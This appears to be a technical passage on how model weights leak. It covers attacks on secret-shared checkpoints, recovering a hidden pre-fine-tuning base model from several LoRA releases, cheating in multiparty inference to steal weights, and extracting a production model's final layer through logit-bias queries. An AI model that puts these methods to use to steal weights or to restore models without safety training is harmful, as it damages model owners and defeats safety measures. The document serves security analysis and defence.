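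These guarantees all require a large enough number of holders, so they don't cover a 3-of-5 arrangement. In the earlier 2-of-3 example, the secret is twice Alice's share minus Bob's, modulo 101. Suppose a thief learns that Alice's share of 95 is in the nineties and that Bob's share of 52 is in the fifties. Twice Alice's share minus Bob's is then between 121 and 148, so the weight is between 20 and 47. The thief has ruled out almost three quarters of the possible values and has a rough estimate of the weight, which may be enough for functional recovery. Boudgoust and Simkin have a stronger attack, which works over any finite field and recovers the whole secret from about $\log_2 t$ bits per share plus a constant, where $t$ is the threshold.

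The guarantee also weakens as the checkpoint grows. Under local leakage, the outputs for two possible values of a weight can differ in probability by a small amount $\varepsilon$, and over a checkpoint of 70 billion weights these differences can add up to 70 billion times $\varepsilon$. The guarantee is useful only if $\varepsilon$ is far below one in 70 billion. This again requires many holders, because $\varepsilon$ shrinks exponentially as their number grows.

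A thief may also combine complete shares with leaked bits. Zhang and colleagues show that each complete share lowers both the number of holders and the threshold by one. If the threshold is 60% of the holders and a thief has the complete shares of 20% of them, the rest form a scheme with a threshold of 40 out of every 80, or 50%, which is still above the 48.9% the proof requires. If the thief has the shares of 30%, the threshold falls to 30 out of every 70, or about 43%, and the proof no longer applies.

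An owner who wants to share 16-bit numbers can use the prime 65,537 instead of the field with 65,536 elements. Each share then needs 17 bits per weight, which adds about 9 GB to a 140 GB share. This gives no proven protection to five holders, but it stops the simplest attack.

### Break-ins spread over many years

A threshold of three gives less protection if a thief has ten years to reach it. The thief can break into one holder this year, another in two years and a third in five years, then combine the stolen shares, even if the holders discover and repair each break-in. Herzberg, Jarecki and colleagues (1995) observe in *Proactive secret sharing* that ordinary threshold schemes are secure only if the thief compromises fewer holders than the threshold during the secret's entire lifetime.

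Moving to a new curve from time to time, as Shamir suggested, solves this, but someone has to make the new shares. If the owner rebuilds the checkpoint to do it, a complete copy exists in one place each time the curve changes. Herzberg and colleagues proposed proactive secret sharing, in which the holders renew their shares without rebuilding the secret. They add random curves whose value at $x = 0$ is zero, which changes the shares without changing the secret.

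Take the shares 95, 52 and 9, which encode the weight 37:

1. Alice draws the slope 20. She keeps 20, sends 40 to Bob and sends 60 to Carol.
2. Bob draws 71. He sends 71 to Alice, keeps $142 - 101 = 41$ and sends $213 - 202 = 11$ to Carol.
3. Carol draws 33. She sends 33 to Alice and 66 to Bob, and keeps 99.
4. Each holder adds the three numbers to the old share, modulo 101. Alice now has 17, Bob has 98 and Carol has 78.
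5. Everyone erases the old shares and the numbers used to change them.

The new shares lie on a line with slope 81 that still passes through 37 at $x = 0$. A thief who copied Alice's 95 before the refresh and Bob's 98 after it would calculate a weight of 92 instead of 37. These two numbers fit every possible weight, because the thief doesn't know how much the slope changed.

The holders can use a similar step to update the model safely. To raise the weight from 37 to 40, the owner sends each holder a point on a new random line that passes through 3 at $x = 0$, and each holder adds it to their share. This hides the change from each holder, whereas reusing the slope would reveal it.

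Refreshing does not protect against a thief who collects enough shares to reach the threshold between two refreshes. A holder under the thief's control during a refresh counts as compromised both before and after it. In the example, the 71 that Alice receives from Bob is his slope, and the 33 from Carol is hers. A thief who reads Alice's messages can therefore work out that the total slope rose by 20 + 71 + 33 = 124, or 23 modulo 101, and convert any old share of Bob's or Carol's into a new one. Refreshing also works only if the holders erase their old shares. If Bob's and Carol's old shares survive on backup tapes, a thief who steals both tapes years later can recover the weight as it was when the backups were made.

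A dishonest holder can also damage the model. If Alice used a line that passes through 5 at $x = 0$, the weight would change from 37 to 42 without anyone noticing. The holders need a way to check one another's lines without seeing the slopes. An attacker who delays messages can also disrupt a protocol that expects them by a deadline. In *APSS*, Zhou, Schneider and Van Renesse designed a refresh protocol that does not rely on deadlines, and proved it correct.

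Refreshing shares of a full checkpoint among five holders requires sending 2.8 TB of data, because each holder sends 140 GB to each of the other four. An owner who encrypts the checkpoint before dispersing it needs to refresh only the shares of the key, which takes 640 bytes at 32 bytes per message, not counting the checks. A thief who collected all the encrypted pieces over the years would still need three key shares from the same period. Thieves can also collect shards at different times, but a shard contains readable weights, so its owner needs other ways to change it.

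### Shares of real numbers

Converting weights to whole numbers complicates computing on the shares. *Analog Multi-Party Computing* (2023) notes that the conversion introduces rounding errors and calculations can overflow the finite field. To avoid these problems, Soleymani, Mahdavifar and Avestimehr built a version of Shamir's scheme that works directly on real or complex numbers, described in *Privacy-Preserving Distributed Learning in the Analog Domain* (2020). They acknowledge that its secrecy is no longer perfect.

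A simplified version of the scheme shows why. Suppose all weights lie between −0.5 and 0.5, and the owner picks each slope uniformly at random between −1 and 1. If the weight is −0.13 and the slope is 0.58, Alice's share is 0.45. Any permitted weight could have produced this share, so she can't rule any out. But if the weight is 0.40 and the slope is 0.95, her share is 1.35. Since the slope is at most 1, she knows the weight is at least 0.35. Modular arithmetic avoids this because a sum that passes 100 starts again from 0. Real numbers offer no equivalent protection, because no probability distribution spreads evenly over all of them.

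Larger random numbers reduce the leak. If the slopes range from $-B$ to $B$, the distributions of Alice's share for two weights $w$ and $w'$ differ by

$$\frac{|w - w'|}{2B},$$

where 0 means that they are identical and 1 that they never overlap. For the weights −0.5 and 0.5, this is one half when $B = 1$ and one in 2,000 when $B = 1{,}000$.

Even the smaller leak matters when the thief has shares of 70 billion weights. Suppose $B = 1{,}000$, a typical weight is about 0.05 in size, and Alice suspects that the hidden model is one she already has a copy of. She multiplies each of her shares by the corresponding weight in her copy and adds up the products. The random slopes mostly cancel in this sum, while the contributions from matching weights accumulate. The slopes have a standard deviation of about 577, so if her guess is right, the sum will on average exceed what chance would produce by

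$$\frac{0.05 \times \sqrt{70{,}000{,}000{,}000}}{577} \approx 23$$

standard deviations. That is effectively proof. With ordinary Shamir shares, the same test would tell her nothing.

The owner can't make the random numbers as large as necessary, because computers store real numbers with limited precision. In the standard 16-bit floating-point format, the numbers just below 1,000 are 0.5 apart, so adding 950 to a weight of −0.13 would give exactly 950 after rounding, and the weight would be lost. In the 32-bit format they are about 0.00006 apart, which preserves roughly four decimal places of the weight but doubles the storage. Soleymani and colleagues describe the same trade-off between secrecy and accuracy. In their experiment, four servers trained a simple classifier on pictures of handwritten digits, and it was nearly as accurate as one trained in the ordinary way. They wanted to keep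 the training data private during a computation. An owner who wants to store a checkpoint for years has little reason to accept the leak, since storage involves no calculations that could overflow.

### A hidden base model behind several fine-tunes

Related releases can reveal a hidden model even without secret sharing. A company might keep its base model private and publish several models fine-tuned from it, for example to prevent people from using a version without safety training. *Recovering the Pre-Fine-Tuning Weights of Generative Models* (Horwitz, Kahana and Hoshen, 2024) showed that the published models can be enough to reconstruct the private one.

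The attack applies to models fine-tuned with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common method that saves memory. LoRA leaves the original weight matrix unchanged and trains a correction to it, which is the product of a tall, narrow matrix and a short, wide one. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns and a correction of rank 16, LoRA trains about 131,000 numbers, whereas ordinary fine-tuning can change all 16.8 million independently. The developer then usually adds the correction to the original matrix and publishes only the sum.

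If $W$ is a matrix of the hidden base model, the corresponding matrix in the $i$-th published model is

$$W'_i = W + M_i, \qquad \mathrm{rank}(M_i) \le r.$$

The correction $M_i$ may change every entry of the matrix, but it is a sum of at most $r$ matrices, each made by multiplying one column of numbers by one row. A single published model is not enough to separate $W$ from $M_i$. Subtracting the second published model from the first cancels $W$ and leaves $M_1 - M_2$, just as subtracting Alice's shares cancelled the reused slope.

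With more releases, an attacker can work out which part they all share. In a simple case, each correction changes a different row of the matrix. With two releases, the attacker can see that they differ in two rows but not which release has the original version of each. With three, the two releases that agree on a row must have the original. Real corrections are not confined to separate rows, so the attacker has to look for patterns instead.

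Horwitz and colleagues look for one common matrix and a set of low-rank corrections that together reproduce all the releases as closely as possible:

$$\min_{W,\,M_1,\dots,M_n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left\| W'_i - (W + M_i) \right\|^2 \quad \text{with } \mathrm{rank}(M_i) \le r.$$

Their method, Spectral DeTuning, handles each matrix separately:

1. Take the average of the published matrices as a first estimate of $W$.
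2. Subtract the estimate from each published matrix. Apply a singular value decomposition, which writes the difference as a sum of simple patterns ordered by size, and keep the largest $r$ as the estimate of $M_i$.
3. Subtract each estimated correction from its published matrix, and average the results to get a better estimate of $W$.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the estimates stop changing.

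The method works better if it starts with fewer than $r$ patterns and adds more whenever progress stalls. With this refinement, over 95% of the matrices in the test on Stable Diffusion, an image generator, reached a mean squared error of $10^{-16}$ or less, compared with under 40% without it. The attacker doesn't need to know $r$ in advance and can estimate it by comparing many pairs of releases, because the rank of the difference between two releases is at most the sum of their corrections' ranks. This gave the right ranks in all of the hundreds of combinations that Horwitz and colleagues tried.

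The attack was tested on an image classifier (ViT), Stable Diffusion and the language model Mistral-7B. The Stable Diffusion fine-tunes came from a public website where users share them. The errors below are typical differences per weight, calculated from the reported mean squared errors.

| Hidden model and type of fine-tuning | Releases used | Error of one release | Error of their average | Error after the attack |
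|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT, image classification | 5 | $5 \times 10^{-3}$ | $2 \times 10^{-3}$ | $1 \times 10^{-8}$ |
| Stable Diffusion, personalised images | 5 | $3 \times 10^{-4}$ | $2 \times 10^{-4}$ | $1 \times 10^{-9}$ |
| Mistral-7B, example conversations | 12 | $5 \times 10^{-5}$ | $2 \times 10^{-5}$ | $6 \times 10^{-9}$ |
| Mistral-7B, preferred answers | 8 | $1 \times 10^{-5}$ | $4 \times 10^{-6}$ | $9 \times 10^{-12}$ |

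For practical purposes, this recovery is exact. The recovered Stable Diffusion produced nearly the same images as the original, scoring 0.009 on a measure of visual difference, compared with 0.514 for the fine-tuned models. The recovered Mistral models gave answers very similar to the original's. However, a small error in the weights did not always mean matching output. In the test with preferred answers, the weight error was already low with fewer than eight releases, but the model's text matched the original's only with eight.

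The attack needs no training data and never runs the models. It took less than five minutes for Mistral-7B on a cluster of desktop graphics cards. An attacker who can't see the hidden model can still tell whether the attack has worked, because the remaining mismatch in the formula above was almost perfectly correlated with the true error. If one of the releases comes from a different base model, its differences from the others don't have low rank, so the attacker can spot that release and leave it out.

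Horwitz and colleagues knew of no defence, and an owner can't take back models that people have already downloaded. But the attack depends on low-rank corrections. If the owner fine-tunes all the weights, the change to a matrix may have full rank, and the method then has no simple pattern to remove. They leave that case open and expect it to be the hardest. They also knew of no company that had published several versions of a large language model with safety training done through LoRA, so their Mistral results come from fine-tunes prepared for the study.

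## Serving a model from secret-shared weights

Secure multiparty computation lets an owner run a model without reassembling its weights on any machine. Several servers each hold a share of every weight, and the client sends each server a share of the prompt. The servers then compute the network layer by layer without reassembling the prompt or the activations either.

### Adding and multiplying on shares

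Most of these systems use additive shares, which add up to the secret as in the one-digit scheme. Real systems usually calculate modulo a power of two, such as $2^{64}$. The example here works modulo 10,000 and keeps two decimal places, storing each value as a whole number, so a weight of 0.37 becomes 37 and an activation of 1.20 becomes 120.

Suppose Alice's server holds 6,412 for the weight and 9,051 for the activation, while Bob's holds 3,625 and 1,069. To add the weight and the activation, each server adds its own two numbers, without exchanging any messages with the other. Alice gets 5,463 and Bob gets 4,694, which are shares of 157, the correct sum.

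Multiplication is harder. The product $(w_A + w_B)(x_A + x_B)$ includes the term $w_A x_B$, and neither server has both factors. Beaver published the standard solution in 1991. It uses up a triple of numbers prepared in advance, namely two random numbers $a$ and $b$ and their product $c$:

1. A dealer draws $a = 45$ and $b = 113$, computes $c = 5{,}085$, and gives Alice and Bob shares of all three. (The dealer can draw any number up to 9,999, but small ones keep the arithmetic short.)
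2. Each server subtracts its share of $a$ from its share of the weight, and they exchange the results. Both now know that $d = 37 - 45 = -8$. In the same way they learn that $e = 120 - 113 = 7$.
3. Each server multiplies its share of $b$ by $d$ and its share of $a$ by $e$, and adds both to its share of $c$. Alice also adds $de = -56$.

This works because

$$wx = (a + d)(b + e) = c + db + ea + de.$$

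| Number | Alice's share | Bob's share | Sum modulo 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight $w$ | 6,412 | 3,625 | 37 |
| Activation $x$ | 9,051 | 1,069 | 120 |
| $a$ | 7,300 | 2,745 | 45 |
| $b$ | 4,020 | 6,093 | 113 |
| $c$ | 1,500 | 3,585 | 5,085 |
| Product $wx$ | 384 | 4,056 | 4,440 |

Alice and Bob learn nothing about the weight from the −8, provided they use each triple only once. Reusing $a$ would leak the difference between two weights, just as reusing a slope does. The dealer knows $a$ and could work out the weight from the −8, so the dealer must not see the servers' messages.

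The same formula works for whole matrices, so a matrix multiplication takes a single round of messages, as Das, Azad and Saxena (2026) note in *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference*.

A third server can replace the dealer. *PUMA* (Dong, Lu and colleagues, 2023) splits each number into three random pieces and gives each server two of them. The product of two such numbers has nine terms, and for every term some server holds both factors. Each server adds up three of the terms, hides the result with a random number and sends it to a neighbour. The three random numbers add up to zero, so they cancel out in the product. Each server stores two 64-bit numbers per weight, so it needs about 112 GB for a model with 7 billion weights, compared with 14 GB for an ordinary 16-bit checkpoint.

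### Why rounding and softmax are expensive

The 4,440 in the example stands for 0.4440, which has four decimal places instead of two. Another multiplication would add two more, and the number would soon exceed the modulus. The servers therefore have to drop the last two digits after each multiplication.

The servers can't safely do this separately. Alice's 384 would become 3 and Bob's 4,056 would become 40, which gives 0.43 instead of 0.44. That may be close enough. But 8,000 and 6,440 are also valid shares of 4,440, and they would become 80 and 64, which gives 1.44. The error is large because the original shares add up to more than 10,000. To correct it, the servers have to find out whether the sum of their shares passed the modulus, without showing each other the shares.

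A comparison like this takes much more work than a multiplication. The servers typically convert the numbers into shares of individual bits and evaluate a circuit on them, exchanging messages along the way. Each comparison also produces a shared bit that neither server can read, so the servers can't tell which calculations they could skip. They have to compute every possible result and multiply each one by 0 or 1.

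Language models need many comparisons. In the attention part of each layer, softmax turns a list of scores into positive numbers that add up to one, which requires exponentials and a division. Dong and colleagues compute it as follows:

1. Find the largest score by repeated comparison, and subtract it from all the scores so that none is positive.
2. Replace $e^x$ with $(1 + x/32)^{32}$, which takes one addition and five squarings. For $x = -1$ this gives 0.362 instead of 0.368. Scores below −14 count as zero, since their exponentials are too small for the number format.
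3. Add up the results, compute one reciprocal and multiply every entry by it.

They treat GeLU, another non-linear step, as zero below −4 and as a straight line above 3, with two polynomials in between. With the approximations, perplexity on three sizes of GPT-2 rose by less than 0.02, and LLaMA-7B produced the same words as it did without encryption. Some substitutes need less computation but can make the model less accurate. MPCFormer replaces softmax with a quadratic function, and *Comet* (2025) explains that the model then needs additional training to restore the lost accuracy.

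More recent systems do much of the work in advance. *FuseFSS* (Ma, Li and Schmid, 2026) uses function secret sharing, in which the two servers reveal a value with a fresh random mask added to it. Each server then applies a key that the dealer made for that mask, and gets its share of the comparison's answer without sending anything more. The keys take up a lot of space, and the servers can use each one only once. Non-linear steps and rounding still took 42% of the running time for BERT-base, a text model with 110 million weights.

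### What each party sees

| Party | Sees | Learns about the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Alice's server alone | One share of every number, and masked differences such as −8 | Nothing |
| Dealer | The triples and keys | Nothing, without the servers' messages |
| Client | Its own prompt and the output | Whatever the output reveals |
| Alice's and Bob's servers together | Both shares of every number | Everything |

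The servers also know the architecture, the size of each matrix and usually the length of the prompt. If the protocol used only triples, more computing power would not help Alice. Comparison keys weaken this guarantee slightly, because they hide the masks only from someone who can't break the underlying cryptography.

If Alice and Bob collude, they can add their shares and recover the whole checkpoint, and nobody else would notice. In PUMA, any two of the three servers can do the same. The protection therefore depends on who runs the servers. *Beyond Latency* (2026) points out that independence is hard to guarantee when a single provider hosts all the servers in one place. Secret sharing in that setup still protects the weights from a thief who breaks into one machine, but not from an administrator with access to all of them.

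### Parties that break the rules

Most of these guarantees assume semi-honest parties, who follow the protocol but try to learn what they can from the messages they receive. Of the 62 systems Das and colleagues reviewed, 55 make this assumption and only four protect against parties who deviate from the protocol.

Alice can easily cheat by adding 100 to her share of the product. The result changes from 4,440 to 4,540, and Bob can't tell because he never sees it. Jagielski, Escudero and colleagues (2025) explain in *Covert Attacks on Machine Learning Training in Passively Secure MPC* that a dishonest party can add such errors in nearly all semi-honest protocols. They used these errors to corrupt models during training and to extract private training data, with essentially no risk of detection. This undermines the common argument that established companies wouldn't cheat for fear of damaging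 their reputations.

In many two-party systems, the client runs one side of the computation and the model's owner runs the other. Lehmkuhl and co-authors showed that a cheating client can also steal the owner's weights. Their attack targets ReLU, a common step that replaces negative numbers with zero. The client adds a large constant to each number just before this step, making it positive, so ReLU leaves it unchanged. The layers then only multiply and add, which makes their weights much easier to solve for.

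Some protocols detect the errors and stop before anything leaks, though *Comet* notes that this makes them significantly slower. According to *Private Transformer Inference in MLaaS* (2025), a party can prevent even a secure protocol from producing an answer by refusing to send data, though the data stays private.

### How long an answer takes

PUMA was the first system to run a model as large as LLaMA-7B from secret-shared weights. In 2023, it took 200 seconds to produce one token (a word or part of a word) from an eight-token prompt. Its three servers exchanged 1.8 GB over a fast network with a round trip of 0.1 milliseconds. BumbleBee, which uses two servers, took 832 seconds, according to the comparison in *Practical Secure Inference Algorithm for Fine-tuned Large Language Model* (2025).

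Graphics cards and prepared keys have since cut this to about nine seconds, even with a longer prompt. Ma and colleagues tested FuseFSS against Sigma, an earlier system of the same type, on two servers with one graphics card each.

| System and model | Servers | Prompt | Time for one pass | Data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PUMA, LLaMA-7B | 3 | 8 tokens | 200 s | 1.8 GB of messages |
| Sigma, LLaMA-7B | 2 and a dealer | 64 tokens | 10.9 s | 146 GB of keys |
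| FuseFSS, LLaMA-7B | 2 and a dealer | 64 tokens | 8.9 s | 134 GB of keys |
| FuseFSS, LLaMA-3.1-8B | 2 and a dealer | 64 tokens | 10.6 s | 160 GB of keys |

The times for Sigma and FuseFSS exclude preparation. FuseFSS took about five seconds to generate the keys for LLaMA-7B, but the servers then have to receive and store them. If every token needed a full pass of this size, a 200-token answer would take half an hour and use 27 TB of keys. Ma and colleagues also treat the weights as public by default and hide only the prompt and the activations. Their method can be combined with secret weights, but that may take longer.

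The network matters just as much. BERT-base took 1.15 seconds in the same tests, but the projected time is 9.94 seconds for servers 4 milliseconds apart with a connection of 400 MB per second. These figures imply about 1,100 rounds of messages. With the 70-millisecond round trip that *Beyond Latency* assumes for servers in different places, the waiting alone would take 78 seconds. Independent operators in distant data centres make collusion less likely but the model much slower.

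It is hard to say how much faster the field as a whole has become, because Das and colleagues found only one pair of systems with directly comparable published results among the 1,891 pairs in their review. They also found that the largest model run with conventional cryptographic protection has 13 billion weights, a record that has stood since 2024. For a model with 70 billion, they project minutes to hours of computing per token and terabytes of communication for the setup. *From Models to Services* (2026) likewise puts the delay orders of magnitude above that of ordinary inference. At present, an owner could protect a small model this way if users were willing to wait, but not a frontier model with many users.

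### What the answers reveal

However well the servers hide the weights, the client receives the model's real answers, which depend on the weights. Dong and colleagues state that PUMA does not protect against attacks based on these answers. Any attack that works through ordinary queries therefore works here too.

Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, showed that such queries can reveal exact information about commercial models. They recovered the final layer, which turns the model's last list of activations into a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. If the layer's matrix is $W$ and the activations for prompt $p$ are $g(p)$, the logits are

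$$z(p) = W\,g(p).$$

There are far more logits than activations. LLaMA-7B, for example, computes 32,000 logits from 4,096 activations.

A model with one final activation, a vocabulary of three tokens and the weights (2, 3, 5) gives the logits (2, 3, 5) when a prompt produces the activation 1, and (8, 12, 20) when a prompt produces the activation 4. All the outputs are multiples of one list, so the attacker can infer that there is only one activation and that the weights are in the ratio 2 : 3 : 5. The scale of the weights remains unknown, because weights of (1, 1.5, 2.5) with activations twice as large would give the same logits.

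With $h$ activations, every output is a mixture of $h$ lists. The attacker collects the logits for more than $h$ random prompts in a matrix $Q$ and applies a singular value decomposition, $Q = U \Sigma V^\top$. The number of patterns that aren't negligibly small is $h$. In a test on Pythia-1.4B, an open model with 2,048 final activations, this number rose with each query until it reached 2,048 and then stopped. The decomposition also gives the weights, since

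$$U\Sigma = WG$$

for some unknown matrix $G$ with $h$ rows and columns. $G$ plays the role of the unknown scale in the small example, and no query can determine it completely. On six open models, the recovered weights matched the real ones with an error of at most $6 \times 10^{-4}$ after alignment, compared with $2 \times 10^{-2}$ for random weights.

Someone who has the earlier layers doesn't face this ambiguity and can solve for $W$ directly, as in the two-weight network. Zanella-Béguelin and co-authors had used a similar method in 2021 to extract a private final layer from a model whose other layers were public.

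Commercial services don't return all the logits, but some returned the log-probabilities of the five most likely tokens and let users add a bias to the logits of chosen tokens. Carlini and colleagues used a large bias to push four tokens at a time into the top five, alongside a fixed reference token. After correcting for the bias, the difference between two tokens' log-probabilities equals the difference between their logits. Repeating this for the whole vocabulary gave them every logit relative to the reference token.

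In "Stealing Part of a Production Language Model", researchers recovered the final layer of OpenAI's ada model for about $4 and that of babbage for about $12, with OpenAI's permission. They also found the number of final activations in three other models, including two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, and OpenAI confirmed that all the numbers were correct. Finding this number cost $200 for one GPT-3.5 version and $800 for the other. The researchers estimated that recovering the full final layers of these two versions would cost $2,000 and $8,000, but did not extract them.

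The final layer holds a small share of a model's weights, about 131 million in LLaMA-7B, or 2% of the total. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend the attack to earlier layers because of the non-linear steps. They also saw no immediate practical use for the stolen layer, though the number of final activations gives a hint of a model's overall size.

OpenAI and Google changed their services after learning of the attack, to prevent it or make it more expensive. Stopping users from combining biases with log-probabilities makes the attack about ten times as expensive. The attack remains possible without any log-probabilities, because an attacker can adjust the biases until a different token becomes the most likely. The best method of this kind needed 3.7 queries per logit instead of 0.25. Removing the bias option would block all of these attacks, but the option has legitimate uses.

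Servers that compute on shares could also return only the chosen token, though this would require more comparisons. It becomes harder to defend the model by watching for suspicious queries, because no server can read the prompts. Ma and colleagues suggest controlling who has access, limiting the number of queries and checking outputs when the service reveals them.

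## Predicting missing weights from the ones present

Most divided models consist of plain shards. Suppose a thief has copied some of them and can train them further on public data, but can't query the complete model. How much the thief can infer about the missing weights then depends on how closely the weights of a trained network are related.

### Filling in a neuron's weights

In their best case, Denil, Shakibi and colleagues predicted more than 95% of a network's weights from the rest without any loss of accuracy (*Predicting Parameters in Deep Learning*, 2013). This sounds alarming for anyone who relies on shards.

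Most of their networks recognise images. In the first layer, each neuron can have one weight for every pixel, so its weights form a small picture. These pictures are usually smooth, so a weight tends to be close to an average of the weights for neighbouring pixels.

Suppose a neuron's weights for two pixels are 0.30 and 0.34, and the weight for the pixel between them is missing. The method assumes that two weights become less similar as the distance $d$ between their pixels grows, for example as $e^{-d^2/2}$. This similarity is 0.61 for adjacent pixels and 0.14 for pixels two apart. The predicted weights are

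$$\mathbf{w} = \mathbf{k}^\top (\mathbf{K} + \lambda \mathbf{I})^{-1}\, \mathbf{w}_{\text{known}},$$

where $\mathbf{K}$ contains the similarities among the known positions, $\mathbf{k}$ contains those between the known positions and all positions, and $\lambda$ is a small number that keeps the prediction stable. With $\lambda = 0$, the formula multiplies each of the two known weights by 0.61/(1 + 0.14), or about 0.53, and adds the results, which gives 0.34. For a pixel far from every known one, the prediction is close to zero.

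Doing this for every neuron splits the layer's weight matrix into two factors:

$$W = UV.$$

$V$ contains the known weights, and $U$ contains the multipliers, which depend only on the positions of the pixels. A layer that connects 784 pixels to 500 neurons has 392,000 weights. With 40 known weights per neuron, $V$ has 20,000 numbers, about 5% of the total.

Neurons in deeper layers have no natural order, so there is no distance between them. Denil and colleagues instead measure how strongly each layer's inputs vary together over the training data. This requires the data and the earlier layers.

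### Networks trained to be predictable

Denil and colleagues tested networks with two hidden layers on handwritten digits and on speech, a convolutional network on small photographs, and single-layer models on two sets of photographs. The convolutional network lost almost no accuracy when the researchers learned 25% of the weights and predicted the others. In the single-layer models, they could predict more than half of the weights without losing much accuracy.

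But Denil and colleagues fixed $U$ in advance and adjusted only $V$, so the predicted weights followed the formula throughout training, unlike those of an independently trained network. They wanted to reduce the number of values that machines have to learn and exchange when they train a network together. The results show that a network can perform well under this restriction, but not that a thief with 5% of an ordinary network's weights can calculate the other 95%.

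An illustration in the paper is closer to the problem of a thief who has only some of a model's weights. It takes features that five models had already learned, keeps a few randomly chosen weights from each, and fills in the rest with the formula. The resulting pictures resemble the originals, but the paper doesn't report the accuracy of a network rebuilt this way.

The method also needs some weights from every neuron. If a shard contains half of the incoming weights of each first-layer neuron in an image network, its holder may be able to predict a blurred version of the other half. If the shard instead contains all the incoming weights of half the neurons, the holder has none of the missing neurons' weights to predict from. The same is true of a missing layer.

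An owner who does train a network to be predictable has to be much more careful with shards. Zhang (2026), in *Sharp Approximation Rates for Neural Networks with Affine Latent Parameterizations*, reviews later methods that compute all of a network's weights from a short list of adjustable numbers. In some experiments, training only hundreds or thousands of these numbers was enough for networks with hundreds of thousands of weights. If the computation only multiplies by fixed numbers and adds, each weight gives one equation for the adjustable numbers. A thief who knows the fixed numbers and has 1,000 suitable weights could then solve for 1,000 adjustable numbers and compute the entire network. This doesn't work on ordinary networks, because their weights aren't computed from such a list. Zhang notes that the predictors used by Denil and colleagues, and their choice of known weights, depend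 on the task and come with no general guarantee.

### Why weights compress

Language models seem to offer better evidence that weights are predictable, because their files can be compressed by almost a third and then recovered exactly. In *70% Size, 100% Accuracy*, Zhang, Sui and colleagues (2025) compressed Llama-3.1-405B from 812 GB to 551 GB.

The saving comes from the number format. Recent language models typically store each weight in 16 bits, with one bit for the sign, eight for the exponent and seven for the mantissa. The weight −0.13, for example, is stored as approximately $-1.04 \times 2^{-3}$, where −3 is the exponent and 1.04 comes from the mantissa. Most weights in a model have similar sizes, so a few exponents are very common. In three language models with 8 to 32 billion weights, *ZipServ* (2026) found that the three most common exponents account for more than 67% of the weights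 and the seven most common for over 95%. An ideal code needs only about 2.6 bits for the exponent instead of eight. The sign and mantissa can barely be compressed, so a whole weight takes about 10.6 bits. In *Approaching Shannon Bound with Lossless LLM Weight Compression*, Tan, Chen and colleagues (2026) similarly found 4 to 5 unnecessary bits per weight in models with 1.5 billion to 405 billion weights.

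The fact that weights compress well doesn't show that one layer can be predicted from another. In *LCT*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026) made the same calculation for independent random numbers drawn from a bell curve. In the same 16-bit format, these need 10.46 bits each, including 2.55 for the exponent. They compress about as well as a language model's weights, even though none of them can be predicted from the others. For the largest groups of weights in the language model Nemotron-H-8B, Zhu and colleagues measured 2.58 to 2.70 bits per exponent. *To Compress or Not?* (2025) uses theory to derive an upper limit of about 2.67 bits for weights that follow a bell curve.

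These measurements can't rule out a connection between layers either. Tan and colleagues count how often each value occurs within a single matrix and calculate the bits per weight from those counts. If layer 20 were an exact copy of layer 19, its counts would still give about 11 bits per weight, even though a thief who had layer 19 would need no further information to reconstruct layer 20. Finding a connection would require testing whether knowing layer 19 reduces the number of bits needed to describe layer 20.

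A thief who lacks half of a 70-billion-weight model can use the overall statistics of the weights to reduce the missing information from 70 GB to about 46 GB. Each missing weight is still about equally likely to be positive or negative. The single guess with the smallest average squared error is the mean of the distribution, which is close to zero, and filling a missing layer with zeros amounts to leaving it out.

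### Whether a neighbouring layer is a better guess

*DOCS* (2025) introduces a similarity score for weight matrices and applies it to several language models, including Google's gemma-2-27b-it. Neighbouring layers scored higher than distant ones, although the first and last layers also resembled each other somewhat.

A high score of this kind does not mean that the individual numbers match. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SHARP*, compared adjacent layers of Llama2-7b using the relative error

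$$\frac{\|W_{i+1} - W_i\|}{\|W_i\|}$$

and describe their weights as quite different. If two matrices have the same overall size, guessing zero for one of them gives a relative error of 1, while using an unrelated matrix gives about 1.41. A neighbour is therefore a better guess than zero only if the correlation between the two exceeds one half. This is a lot to ask, because the order of the neurons inside a layer is arbitrary. Even if two layers did nearly the same work, the weights at matching positions could belong to different neurons.

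The activations before and after a layer are much more alike than the weights of neighbouring layers. Each layer of a language model adds its result to the activations that it receives:

$$X_{i+1} = X_i + f_i(X_i).$$

When a layer adds little to its input, the activations before and after it are similar, whatever its weights are. Wang and colleagues cite earlier work that found a cosine similarity above 95% between the activations at consecutive layers. This similarity gives some hope of repairing a model with missing layers, even if nobody can predict their weights.

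### Removing layers and repairing the gaps

Wang and colleagues wanted to fit language models onto phones by storing fewer layers and reusing them. Each of the 32 layers in Llama2-7b has an attention part, which combines information from different words, and a larger part called an MLP, which processes each position separately. They kept all the attention parts and replaced some MLPs with copies from earlier layers.

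Replacing a single MLP with the one before it usually had little effect, except near the first and last layers. Replacing 14 at once raised the perplexity on mathematical text from 3.0 to 2,171. Leaving out the same 14 MLPs raised it only to 28.3, so zeros were a much better guess than the neighbours' weights.

To repair the model, they added a low-rank correction to each copied matrix, similar to LoRA. The corrections were about 13% of the size of the weights they helped to replace. Wang and colleagues fitted them in two stages:

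1. They ran the original model on a tenth of the training examples and adjusted each correction until the copied MLP gave nearly the same outputs as the one it replaced. This brought the perplexity down to 4.8.
2. They trained all the corrections together on about 50,000 examples, which reduced it to 3.2.

A thief can't carry out the first stage, because it requires the outputs of the missing MLPs. Wang and colleagues also tried the second stage alone, which a thief could do, and reached 3.8. Leaving the 14 MLPs out and training the same number of additional weights also gave 3.8. So in this test, when the original MLPs were unavailable, using the neighbours' weights worked no better than leaving the MLPs out.

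These perplexities make the repair look better than it is, because the training and test examples came from the same collections. On one of the five, the repaired model had a lower perplexity than the original (4.3 compared with 4.5). When the model was trained on general instructions instead of mathematical text, its perplexity on mathematical text was 4.6 rather than 3.2. Wang and colleagues also repaired the model with a broader mixture of 0.7 billion tokens, compared with the 2 trillion used to train Llama2. After both stages of this repair, the model did almost as well as the original on tests of scientific and general knowledge, but its score on GSM8k, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 14.2% to 3.6%.

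Yun, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Ghosted Layers*, removed entire layers, including the attention parts. They ran the original model on 32 passages of 2,048 tokens each and recorded the activations just before and just after the layers they planned to remove. They then looked for one matrix $M$ that predicts the change between the two:

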